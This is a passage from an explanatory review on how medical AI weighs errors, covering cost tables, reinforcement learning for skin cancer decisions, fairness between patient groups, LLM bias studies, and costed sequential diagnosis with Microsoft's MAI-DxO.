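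*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one model guides several decisions. For example, a doctor might use the same heart-risk estimate to recommend exercise and to prescribe statins. The net benefit of the first decision counts patients correctly sent to an exercise programme, while that of the second counts patients correctly given a drug. Before adding them, the analyst must decide how much a correct exercise referral is worth relative to a correct prescription.

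The same difficulty can arise with groups of patients. One group might have little to gain or lose from a drug and a threshold of 10%, while a frail group, for whom the drug could be a matter of life or death, has a threshold of 11%. A threshold reflects only the ratio of harm to benefit, so the two groups look almost alike even though the decision matters far more for the second. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore weight each threshold by how much is at stake there. They compared four ways of choosing patients for heart disease prevention, using data from the Framingham Heart Study, and both their measure and the ordinary one ranked the fullest model first or joint first. The weighting changed little in that case, though it could matter more if the models' curves crossed.

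### More than two diagnoses

A single threshold is enough for a choice between two actions on one disease. For several diagnoses, cost-sensitive classification instead uses a table of costs, one for each combination of true condition and decision. The software multiplies each cost by the probability of the condition, adds the results for each decision, and picks the decision with the lowest total. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) states this rule for any number of classes. With two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains. If all errors cost the same, the rule picks the most probable class.

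The costs below are invented. Actinic keratosis is a precancerous patch of skin that doctors usually treat locally. Lesion 1 has a 10% probability of being a melanoma, 30% of being an actinic keratosis and 60% of being a mole. For lesion 2 the probabilities are 2%, 38% and 60%.

| Decision | Cost if melanoma | Cost if actinic keratosis | Cost if mole | Expected cost, lesion 1 | Expected cost, lesion 2 |
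|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | 20 | 3 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Treat locally | 15 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | **0.9** |
| Excise | 0 | 1 | 2 | **1.5** | 1.6 |

Both lesions are most likely moles, so software that acted on the most likely diagnosis would dismiss both. Software that used the table would recommend excision for the first and local treatment for the second. A clinic can apply such a table to an existing model's probabilities, or developers can use it during training so that the model learns to avoid the mistakes with the largest penalties.

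### A reward table for skin cancer

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) tried the training approach in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. They began with an ordinary image classifier, trained on 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions to assign probabilities to seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a more common and less deadly cancer), actinic keratosis and four benign conditions. On a separate test set of 1,511 images, the classifier recognised only 61.4% of melanomas.

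Three dermatologists then agreed on a reward table, with a row for each true diagnosis and a column for each answer the software might give. Rewards and penalties varied by cancer type, on the principle that missing a melanoma should carry a larger penalty than missing another skin cancer.

The team used the table as the reward function for reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy that maximises accumulated reward. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to predict the reward that will follow each possible action. The network received the classifier's probabilities and internal description of the image, and its possible actions were the seven diagnoses. During training it usually chose the diagnosis with the highest predicted reward, sometimes tried another, and adjusted its predictions using the reward from the table. Because the diagnosis for one image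 does not affect the next image, this first experiment was close to cost-sensitive classification. The number of images in each training sequence made little difference to the results.

On the same test set, sensitivity for melanoma rose to 79.5%, or about 136 of the 171 melanomas, up from 105. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma rose from just under 80% to 87.1%. The first model had classified most of the newly found melanomas as moles. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 77.8% to 79.2%, but so did the number of misdiagnosed images, from 298 to 333. This is possible if the average weights each diagnosis equally, because moles make up 908 of the 1,511 images but only one of the diagnoses. A clinic that sees mostly moles would miss fewer melanomas but get more wrong answers in total, a trade-off the dermatologists built into their reward table.

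The next experiment tested whether the change helped doctors. Working online, 89 dermatologists diagnosed lesions from images and chose how to manage them, first alone and then with the probabilities from one of the two models.

| Dermatologists' results (%) | No support | With the original model | With the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4 | 69.4 | 83.9 |
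| Best management chosen | 57.4 | 61.7 | 65.3 |

Some of the gain over no support may come from looking at the same image twice, but this applies equally to both models, so it cannot explain why the reward-trained model helped more. Barata and colleagues think it did so because it was less overconfident when wrong. The setting was also artificial in that two of every ten images showed a melanoma, the participants were volunteers, and their decisions affected no patients.

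### Simple thresholds against the learned policy

These results show that it helps to tell software which mistakes are worse, but they don't show that doing so requires reinforcement learning. Barata and colleagues tested whether it was needed by asking experienced dermatologists for both reward tables and threshold probabilities. Ten gave complete answers. The team applied the thresholds to the original model's probabilities and compared the result with policies learned from the rewards. The baseline was a naive policy that acted on the most probable diagnosis.

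With only two options, dismissal or excision, the thresholds and the learned policy performed about equally well. The thresholds led to the excision of 85.4% of melanomas and the learned policy 82.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The naive policy led to the excision of 68.4%.

When local treatment was added as a third option, the thresholds mismanaged only 5.2% of the 307 cancers and precancerous lesions (about 16), compared with 13.4% (about 41) for the learned policy and 21.8% (about 67) for the naive policy. The threshold method checked for melanoma first, then for any malignancy, and then for the less dangerous conditions, which may have helped. The two methods may also have used different exchange rates between errors, because an expert's reward table and the same expert's thresholds need not imply the same rates. The threshold method is also simpler, and a clinic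 can change a threshold without retraining anything.

The third scenario was closer to the kind of problem reinforcement learning was designed for. It involved 524 high-risk patients in Vienna, who had 7,320 benign lesions, nearly all of them moles, and 55 early melanomas. The policy's options now included monitoring a lesion, and it was trained on the total reward for all of a patient's lesions.

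| Policy | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients losing more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Learned from rewards | 34 | 23 |

The learned policy does better than the lowest thresholds on both aims, since it removes more melanomas and far fewer patients lose several harmless moles. Of the melanomas it does not remove, it monitors 11, which the experts considered acceptable for such slow-growing tumours, and dismisses 10.

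The policy achieves this partly by monitoring 3,045 (41.6%) of the benign lesions. That is almost six per patient, and about 277 for every melanoma it monitors. Each one needs further photographs and gives the patient something to worry about, although one visit can cover several moles. The treating dermatologists appear to have selected even more for monitoring, namely all 7,320 benign lesions. Whether the policy monitors too many depends on the penalty for monitoring a harmless mole, and only physicians set that penalty. Barata and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that doctors and patients draw up future tables together.

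The monitoring result also has the weakest evidence of the three. It rests on 55 melanomas from one city, and the team trained and tested the policy on different portions of the same group of patients. They report that changing the original reward table made the results slightly different or worse. If that holds generally, editing the table may change a policy's behaviour less reliably than moving a threshold does.

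### Later work

Direct replications are hard to find, but newer studies address parts of the result. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that PanDerm, a skin model from 2025, helped 41 clinicians raise their accuracy on melanoma from 69% to 83%. The readers and models differ, so these figures don't show which system is better, but they suggest that a stronger image model can produce gains similar in size to those from the reward table. *Skin-R1* (2025) also trains a skin diagnosis model by reinforcement learning. Its reward function has separate terms for the format of the answer, the level of detail in the diagnosis and telling malignant from benign lesions, so the relative size of these terms determines how the model trades one goal against another.

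Other developers build the penalties for errors into ordinary training. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) does this for diseases graded by severity, using a table of penalties that can be larger for underestimates than for overestimates. When the penalties were unequal, its method ranked first or second on total misclassification cost for every type of network tested.

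*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) reduced critical errors on four sets of medical images, including skin photographs, by penalising the mistakes that could send a sick patient home. The paper acknowledges that the method produces more false positives, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. It justifies this with the rule that re-examining a healthy patient is acceptable but dismissing an ill one is not. Taken literally, the rule gives avoiding missed illness strict priority over avoiding false positives, so it sets no limit on unnecessary biopsies.

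*Pandora's Regret* (2026) prices each suspected diagnosis using US medical fees for the work-up it would trigger, such as $75.15 for a new-patient visit to a dermatologist. Fees are easier to obtain than expert judgements, but they are another proxy because they omit the patient's time and worry.

A hospital using a large language model could try stating its exchange rate in the prompt. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify the diabetes risk of 768 women as high or low from their records. They told the models how many times worse one error was than the other, using 11 ratios and three wordings of the instruction. A model passed if giving missed cases more weight moved it towards "high" and giving false alarms more weight moved it towards "low".

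Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. These were the larger models with the original wording, and both failed when Liu and colleagues rephrased the sentence. In one case, raising the stated penalty for missed disease made the model less likely to answer "high". With no penalties stated, all four models tended to answer "high", and the most extreme flagged 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 72% of those who did not.

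The Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models date from 2024, and Liu and colleagues did not test models that reason step by step, so newer systems may do better. The models' internal activity contained a usable estimate of each woman's risk, about as good as that of standard statistical methods, but the models failed to combine it properly with the costs. A hospital can leave that step to separate code if it can get a calibrated risk out of the model.

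## Adding fairness between patient groups as an aim

A threshold or a reward table sets how much each kind of error counts, regardless of which patient it affects. A model can therefore meet a hospital's chosen trade-off between errors overall while missing far more cases in one group of patients than in another. To prevent this, developers need a definition of fairness, and the common definitions conflict with one another.

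### Equal errors, calibration and the worst-off group

A model has equal error rates, or equalised odds, when its sensitivity and false-positive rate are each the same in every group. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that covers only sensitivity.

Calibration within groups requires the risk estimates to be right within each group. Worst-group performance is the model's performance on the group for which it does worst, regardless of the gaps between groups. All three definitions need results for each group, but according to *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, most studies of models that combine images, records and other data report only overall performance.

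Equal error rates and calibration conflict when one group has more disease than the other. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk estimate of either 50% or 10%, and these estimates are correct in both groups. The hospital flags the patients with an estimate of 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 200 |
| Patients with a 50% estimate (sick among them) | 500 (250) | 250 (125) |
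| Patients with a 10% estimate (sick among them) | 500 (50) | 750 (75) |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 62.5% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 16% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses a much larger share of the sick patients in group 2. Now suppose that another model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups. The meaning of its flag follows from a short formula:

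odds of disease after a flag = odds of disease in the group × (sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate)

The last term is 4 for both groups, but the starting odds are 3 to 7 in group 1 and 1 to 4 in group 2. A flagged patient therefore has a 63% chance of being sick in group 1 and a 50% chance in group 2. A doctor who reads the flag as the same risk for everyone will be wrong about at least one group. A risk score can satisfy both definitions only if the disease rates are equal or the model makes no errors.

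### Penalties, constraints, thresholds and minimax

The next table compares three invented models by their error rates in two groups of equal size.

| Model | Error, group 1 (%) | Error, group 2 (%) | Average error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Q | 13 | 16 | 14.5 | 3 |
| R | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The usual method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, which here becomes the average error plus a weight times the gap. P has the lowest total if the weight is below about 0.06, Q if it is between that and 0.5, and R if it is higher. Developers can instead set a constraint on the gap, and if they limit it to two points, only R qualifies.

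Moving from Q to R helps neither group, since group 2's error rate stays the same and group 1's rises. Fairness penalties can produce models like R in practice. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained models on US employment data with men and women as the two groups, and varied the strength of a fairness penalty. The resulting models were far from the Pareto front, so a different model could have served one sex better without serving the other worse. Their alternative gives each group's error its own weight and minimises the weighted sum. Under mild conditions, this yields a model that no other model dominates. An outer procedure searches for the weights that do best on the user's chosen fairness metric.

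Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, include the choice of metric in their definition of fairness. They consider only models that no other model dominates on the groups' errors, and choose the one whose worst-served group has the lowest error. In the table this is Q. R has the same worst-group error but is excluded because Q dominates it. Their algorithm trains a model, raises the weights of groups whose error exceeds the lowest worst-group error so far, and trains again. The finished model does not need a patient's group as an input.

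Group-specific thresholds give each patient group its own risk cut-off without changing the model. Lowering a group's cut-off raises its sensitivity, so if a programme has a fixed number of places, one set of cut-offs equalises sensitivity across groups and fills exactly those places. The method needs no retraining and is easy to reverse, but two patients in different groups with the same risk estimate may receive different care. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, reject the method for health care partly because it makes clinical decisions inconsistent.

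*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that changes the risk scores themselves. It shifts only the highest scores in the disadvantaged group, bringing them closer to the other group's distribution. The user chooses what share of the scores to shift. Shifting more of them can narrow the gap between groups in how well the model ranks patients, but it risks losing more accuracy.

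### The frontier and the effect of limited data

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines the fairness-accuracy frontier as the set of models that no other model dominates when the aims are a low error in each group and a small gap between the groups' errors. Model R is on this frontier because model Q has the lower error but a larger gap. If the groups' errors were the only aims, R would not be on it. A hospital that picks a model from a published frontier therefore needs to know whether the gap was a separate aim. If it was, the frontier can include models that are worse than another model for one group and no better for any other.

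Developers could also compute the exact frontier only with unlimited data. Fallah and colleagues analyse a designer who chooses how much weight to give each of two groups, then fits one linear model for both from a limited number of records. The fitted model misses the intended point on the frontier, and the added error can fall mainly on one group. One group's error can even rise while the other's falls, with the weighted total barely worse. A designer who meant to count both groups equally may therefore deploy a model that favours one.

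Collecting more records reduces the problem, but slowly. The bound on the distance from the intended point shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times as many patients. If the same characteristics predict the outcome similarly in both groups, the designer should collect more records from the group with the larger weight or the more varied characteristics. If the groups differ greatly, roughly equal numbers work better, even when the designer cares more about one group.

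### Experiments on patient data

Early results on fairness penalties were discouraging. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) used records from Stanford's hospitals, a US insurance database and a Boston intensive care unit, each covering between 26,170 and about 8 million patients. They predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions, and compared groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, they trained neural networks with six kinds of penalty, each at ten strengths.

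With few exceptions, penalties for unequal error rates lowered performance in every group, and stronger penalties lowered it further. Calibration generally worsened too. In one case, the strongest penalty for unequal sensitivity between the sexes increased the difference in sensitivity.

Results for demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of risk estimates in every group, were more mixed. In the Stanford readmission model, the AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. A parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties may have exaggerated the trade-off and that constraints might produce a smaller one.

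A model that is fair where its developers trained it may not be fair elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in the share of sick patients whom a model classified as healthy. Between age groups, this gap reached 30 percentage points.

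On further X-rays from the same hospital, methods that reweight groups or remove demographic information from the model worked well. In detecting an enlarged heart, they closed a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, with little change in AUC. But in the models used to identify clear X-rays, smaller gaps in error rates were associated with larger gaps in calibration, as would be expected from the conflict between the two definitions.

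Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A model's overall accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals, and in three more the relationship was weak.

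For example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women and sick men there as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Developers cannot see such a change in advance, but choosing the model that held the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the hospital where the models were trained.

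Later work has considered several attributes at once. Wang and Yang predicted which of 10,673 patients would fail to complete addiction treatment, and which of 9,349 patients with sepsis would die. Their unfairness score averages the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate. The table gives results for the addiction patients.

| Model | AUC | Sensitivity (%) | Unfairness by race (points) | Unfairness by sex (points) |
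|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness aim | 0.864 | 80.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Fair by race | 0.863 | 79.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Fair by sex | 0.859 | 79.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Fair by both | 0.861 | 76.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Narrowing the gap for one attribute slightly widened the gap for the other, and the same happened in the sepsis data. Targeting both attributes narrowed both gaps. The AUC hardly changed, which Wang and Yang count as a success, but sensitivity fell by more than four points while specificity rose. The model ranked patients about as well as before but missed more cases. That would matter to a clinic that cares mostly about missed cases, and it can't be seen from the AUC alone.

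Their second method, in *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025), needs no weights. At each training step, it works out which change to the model would help each aim and removes the part of that change that would harm another aim. For the addiction patients, it reduced the unfairness scores to 3.7 points by race and 4.3 by sex, with an AUC of 0.861. The earlier method did better on both unfairness scores, while the newer one kept slightly higher sensitivity. The newer method still sets an exchange rate between accuracy and fairness by treating all the aims symmetrically, but nobody states what that rate is.

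When there are several attributes, a single figure for each model gives little information about the available choices. In *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) therefore compare whole sets of trade-offs. They measure how close each set comes to the ideal front, how many options it contains and how widely those options are spread. They apply the method to three collections of medical images.

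### Whether fairness must cost accuracy

Like any added requirement, fairness can never raise the best accuracy that a given kind of model could reach on the same data. But any loss of accuracy can be close to zero, and real models are rarely the best possible ones.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much accuracy is lost by adjusting models for fairness in four settings where help is scarce: mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for pupils in El Salvador and crowdfunding for US schools. They set group-specific thresholds on past data and tested them on later data. In the Kansas programme, which had 500 places, the share of people in need whom the unadjusted models identified was 40% to 100% higher among White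 people than among Black people. The adjustment made the two shares nearly equal. In all four settings, the share of selected people who needed help changed by less than one percentage point.

This is compatible with the results of Pfohl and colleagues, who changed how the models were trained. Group-specific thresholds only swap people near the cut-off, who often have similar risks, so a swap reduces accuracy only slightly. But none of the four settings was a clinical prediction task. They also had a fixed number of places, so each extra person in need whom a model selected meant one fewer false alarm. A clinic that finds more cases by lowering a threshold usually gets more false alarms too.

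The minimax method appears to reduce overall accuracy much more. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. An ordinary model was right for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 19.0% of its worst-served group. The minimax model raised accuracy for the worst-served group to 72.6% but lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%.

But the eight groups were defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Among patients who died, a prediction is correct only if it predicted death, so accuracy in those groups is sensitivity. Much of the 13-point fall therefore comes from detecting more deaths, and a lower threshold would have had the same effect. The fall doesn't measure how much performance is lost by making predictions fairer between ages or ethnic groups.

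### Levelling down

A model can equalise error rates between patient groups by making more errors in the group that had fewer, without helping the other group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that many fairness measures cause it. It finds that researchers in the field do not do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down.

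For example, Martinez and colleagues adjusted the outputs of their minimax model to equalise accuracy across the eight groups. The largest gap narrowed from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but average accuracy across the groups fell from 78.3% to 72.3%. The worst-served group did not benefit, as its accuracy went from 72.6% to 72.0%.

Equalising can do harm even when it raises sensitivity in the group where it was lower. In the example with 50% and 10% estimates, suppose the benefit of treating a sick patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold probability is then 20%, so the hospital should flag only the patients with a 50% estimate in both groups. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is equivalent to 188 true positives in group 1 and 94 in group 2.

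The hospital could equalise sensitivity at 62.5% by leaving a quarter of the high-risk patients in group 1 unflagged. This would miss about 63 more sick people and help nobody in group 2. Alternatively, it could raise sensitivity in group 2 to 83% by flagging 417 of the patients with an estimated risk of 10%. This would find 42 more sick people but also flag 375 healthy ones. If four false positives offset one true positive, group 2's net benefit would fall from 94 to 42.

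Critics of equal error rates conclude that developers should make the risk estimates accurate for every group and then set each group's threshold according to the harm and benefit of treatment. A later study by Pfohl and other researchers supports this view. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the study found that building fairness into training typically did not increase net benefit, and it recommended adjusting thresholds after training instead.

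The trade-off returns when places are short. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes judging a model by each group's net benefit before and after its introduction. With enough places, using the best model for each group maximises both the total net benefit and the lowest net benefit of any group. If the clinic cannot treat everyone above the ideal threshold, it has to raise the threshold for at least one group. Keeping the threshold closer to the ideal for the most underserved group raises the lowest net benefit but can reduce the total, and the paper suggests plotting a Pareto front to show how the two trade off. Net benefit also tends to be lower where a disease is rarer, so the group with the lowest net benefit is not always the one the model serves worst.

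The case for calibrated estimates depends on accurate records. Suppose doctors diagnose only half of the cases in group 2. A model trained on their records will estimate half the true risk for everyone in that group, and it will still pass a calibration check, because the check uses the same records. A patient whose true risk is 30% gets an estimate of 15% and falls below the 20% threshold.

Checking for equal error rates may not reveal the problem either, because undiagnosed patients count as healthy. The care-management software that predicted cost instead of need had a similar fault. Martinez and colleagues limit their method to trustworthy labels for the same reason. Finding the error requires a measure that does not depend on who was diagnosed, such as a blood test given to everyone in a sample.

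### Treatment rules that protect the worst-off

The methods so far concern predictions. Fairness can also be an aim of a treatment rule, which assigns each patient a treatment based on their characteristics. Statisticians usually look for the rule with the best average outcome, but this rule can leave some patients very badly off.

In *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, Ethan Fang, Zhaoran Wang and Lan Wang still maximize the average outcome but require outcomes in the lower tail to stay above a chosen level. In an invented example, one drug gives eight in ten patients six more years of life and the other two half a year, while a second drug gives everyone four and a half years. The first has the better average, 4.9 years, but a constraint that nine in ten patients must live at least two more years would select the second. The constraint applies to whichever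 patients do worst, so it doesn't require a list of protected groups.

In *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025) look for treatment rules that maximise a chosen quantile of the outcomes rather than the average. This quantile could be the level that all but the worst-off tenth of patients reach. Their method finds the rule through a series of classification tasks, which standard machine learning can handle.

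A rule that maximises only a low quantile can fail to choose the better treatment for patients whose outcomes lie above it. Suppose half the patients are frail and live one year on drug X or two on drug Y, while the other half are fit and live ten years on X or eight on Y. The lowest tenth are all frail, so the rule gives frail patients Y. It could give fit patients either drug, because whether they live ten years or eight doesn't affect the quantile. Fang, Wang and Wang's rule would give fit patients X, since it still maximises the average.

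*Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2021) raises the related objection that when a rule maximises the median outcome of the whole population, one group's outcomes can decide another group's treatment. It proposes giving each type of patient the treatment with the better median outcome for patients like them. One group's outcomes then no longer affect another group's treatment, but the rule gives no special priority to those who are worst off overall.

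Fairness in who gets a treatment does not guarantee fairness in results, because a treatment given at equal rates may work better in one group. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) treats the two as separate aims and combines them in one method.

### Language models and patients' demographics

A large language model that gives medical advice may have no explicit risk score or threshold to check. Researchers can instead give it the same case several times, changing only the description of the patient.

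*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. The models received each case both without demographic details and with various labels for race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity, and gave more than 1.7 million answers in total. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as the doctors reviewing the cases thought necessary.

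The clinical facts were identical, so differences in how ill the patients were cannot explain these results. The results also show that unfairness can mean extra burden as well as missing care. An unneeded psychiatric assessment takes up a patient's time and causes worry, but a measure that counts only missed diagnoses would not include it. The models all date from before April 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

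US law covers these tools but does not specify which definition of fairness they must meet. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies the ban to decision support tools used in patient care. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity. The decision did not concern the other characteristics.

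Whether a hospital has a duty to identify a tool depends on the tool's inputs. The care-management software did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched only for tools with such inputs would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

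## Weighing diagnostic yield against tests and visits

Thresholds and fairness constraints work with the information already available about a patient. Doctors have to collect that information, and every blood test, scan and return visit burdens the patient. In sequential diagnosis, a doctor or a piece of software chooses at each step whether to order another test or commit to a final diagnosis.

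### When another test is worth its price

Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of having disease A and a 30% chance of having disease B. A correct final diagnosis earns 100 points and a wrong one earns none. A blood test subtracts 5 points and is positive in 90% of patients with B and 10% of patients with A. A biopsy subtracts 15 points and always identifies the disease correctly.

| Plan | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average price of tests | Points after paying for tests |
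|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Blood test, then answer | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Biopsy for everyone | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Blood test, then biopsy only if positive | 97 | 10.1 | **86.9** |
| Both tests for everyone | 100 | 20 | 80 |

After a negative blood test, the patient has a 95% probability of having A, so a biopsy could add only about 5 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. After a positive test, the probability of B is 79%, and a biopsy adds about 21 points. If the burden of a biopsy is valued at between 5 and 21 points, it is therefore worthwhile only after a positive test. If the burden were valued at more than 21 points, a biopsy wouldn't be worthwhile after either result.

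The general rule compares two quantities at each step:

value of continuing = average value after the test result − price of the test

value of stopping = expected value of the best answer available now

The doctor continues if some test makes the first quantity larger. Because the value after one result can depend on further tests, an exact calculation has to work backwards from the last possible test. It also needs the probability of each test result given each disease. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) mention a 1968 program that did this for kidney disease, and explain that such systems never spread widely because experts had to supply all the probabilities.

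### Microsoft's benchmark

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft instead use a language model as the source of medical knowledge. To test this approach, they built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 deliberately difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opens with a few sentences, for example describing a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil have not improved with antibiotics. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

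A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. It does not interpret results. In early trials, it answered "Not Available" when the published case did not mention a test, which revealed that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. It now invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

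Another model, the judge, grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct because the patient's care would then be largely the same as with the published diagnosis. In-house physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, usually because it had been too strict.

The cost estimator counts each visit as $300. A visit includes any number of questions until the next order for tests. The estimator converts each test into a standard US billing code and looks up the price in a large health system's 2023 list. A language model estimates prices for the few tests it cannot match this way.

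### How MAI-DxO chooses tests

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five roles. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" proposes cheaper tests that would be equally informative and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. "Dr. Checklist" checks the test names and the consistency of the reasoning. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

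In the 2025 results below, the panel used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The budgeted version tracks spending and can cancel tests once it has their estimated prices. The ensemble version runs several panels and combines their answers.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
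| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9 | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The budgeted version is more accurate and cheaper than both the physicians and o3 alone. It is only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than o3, or about four cases in 304, so the clear gain over o3 is in cost.

One case shows where such savings can come from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a targeted blood test. This cost $795 and spared the patient the brain scan.

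Choosing among the three versions of MAI-DxO requires deciding how much to spend for an extra correct diagnosis. The ensemble makes 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients than the budgeted version and costs $4,787 more per patient, or about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. On a plot of accuracy against cost, the version without a budget falls slightly below the straight line between the other two, so maximizing a weighted sum of accuracy and cost would never select it, as with policy E in the alert example. The shortfall is only about two cases, however. The ensemble's cost includes every test ordered by any of its panels, counting duplicates once, and a real patient would have to undergo all of them.

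The comparison with physicians was uneven. The 21 doctors were generalists who had to work without search engines, colleagues or textbooks. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the AI results for all 304, although the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

### The version published in *Science*

Microsoft's researchers published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, with GPT-5 as the main model. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts the system with medical AI that examines all of a patient's results at once. This time the researchers also tested physicians who could use reference works and the internet. They solved 36.1% of the complex cases, compared with 22.3% for physicians without such help, according to Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026).

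| Complex cases, 2026 | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36.1 | $4,725 |
| MAI-DxO, strictest budget | 79.6 | $1,303 |
| MAI-DxO, looser budget | 80.9 | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 83.2 | $5,431 |

GPT-5 alone solved 78.9%, so most of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians came from the model rather than the panel of roles. Without a budget, MAI-DxO spent more than the physicians did, but both budgeted versions were more accurate than the physicians and spent less. Moving from the strictest budget to the looser one costs about $72,000 per extra correct diagnosis, and removing the budget costs about $139,000 for each further one. A health system willing to pay $100,000 per extra correct diagnosis would choose the looser budget.

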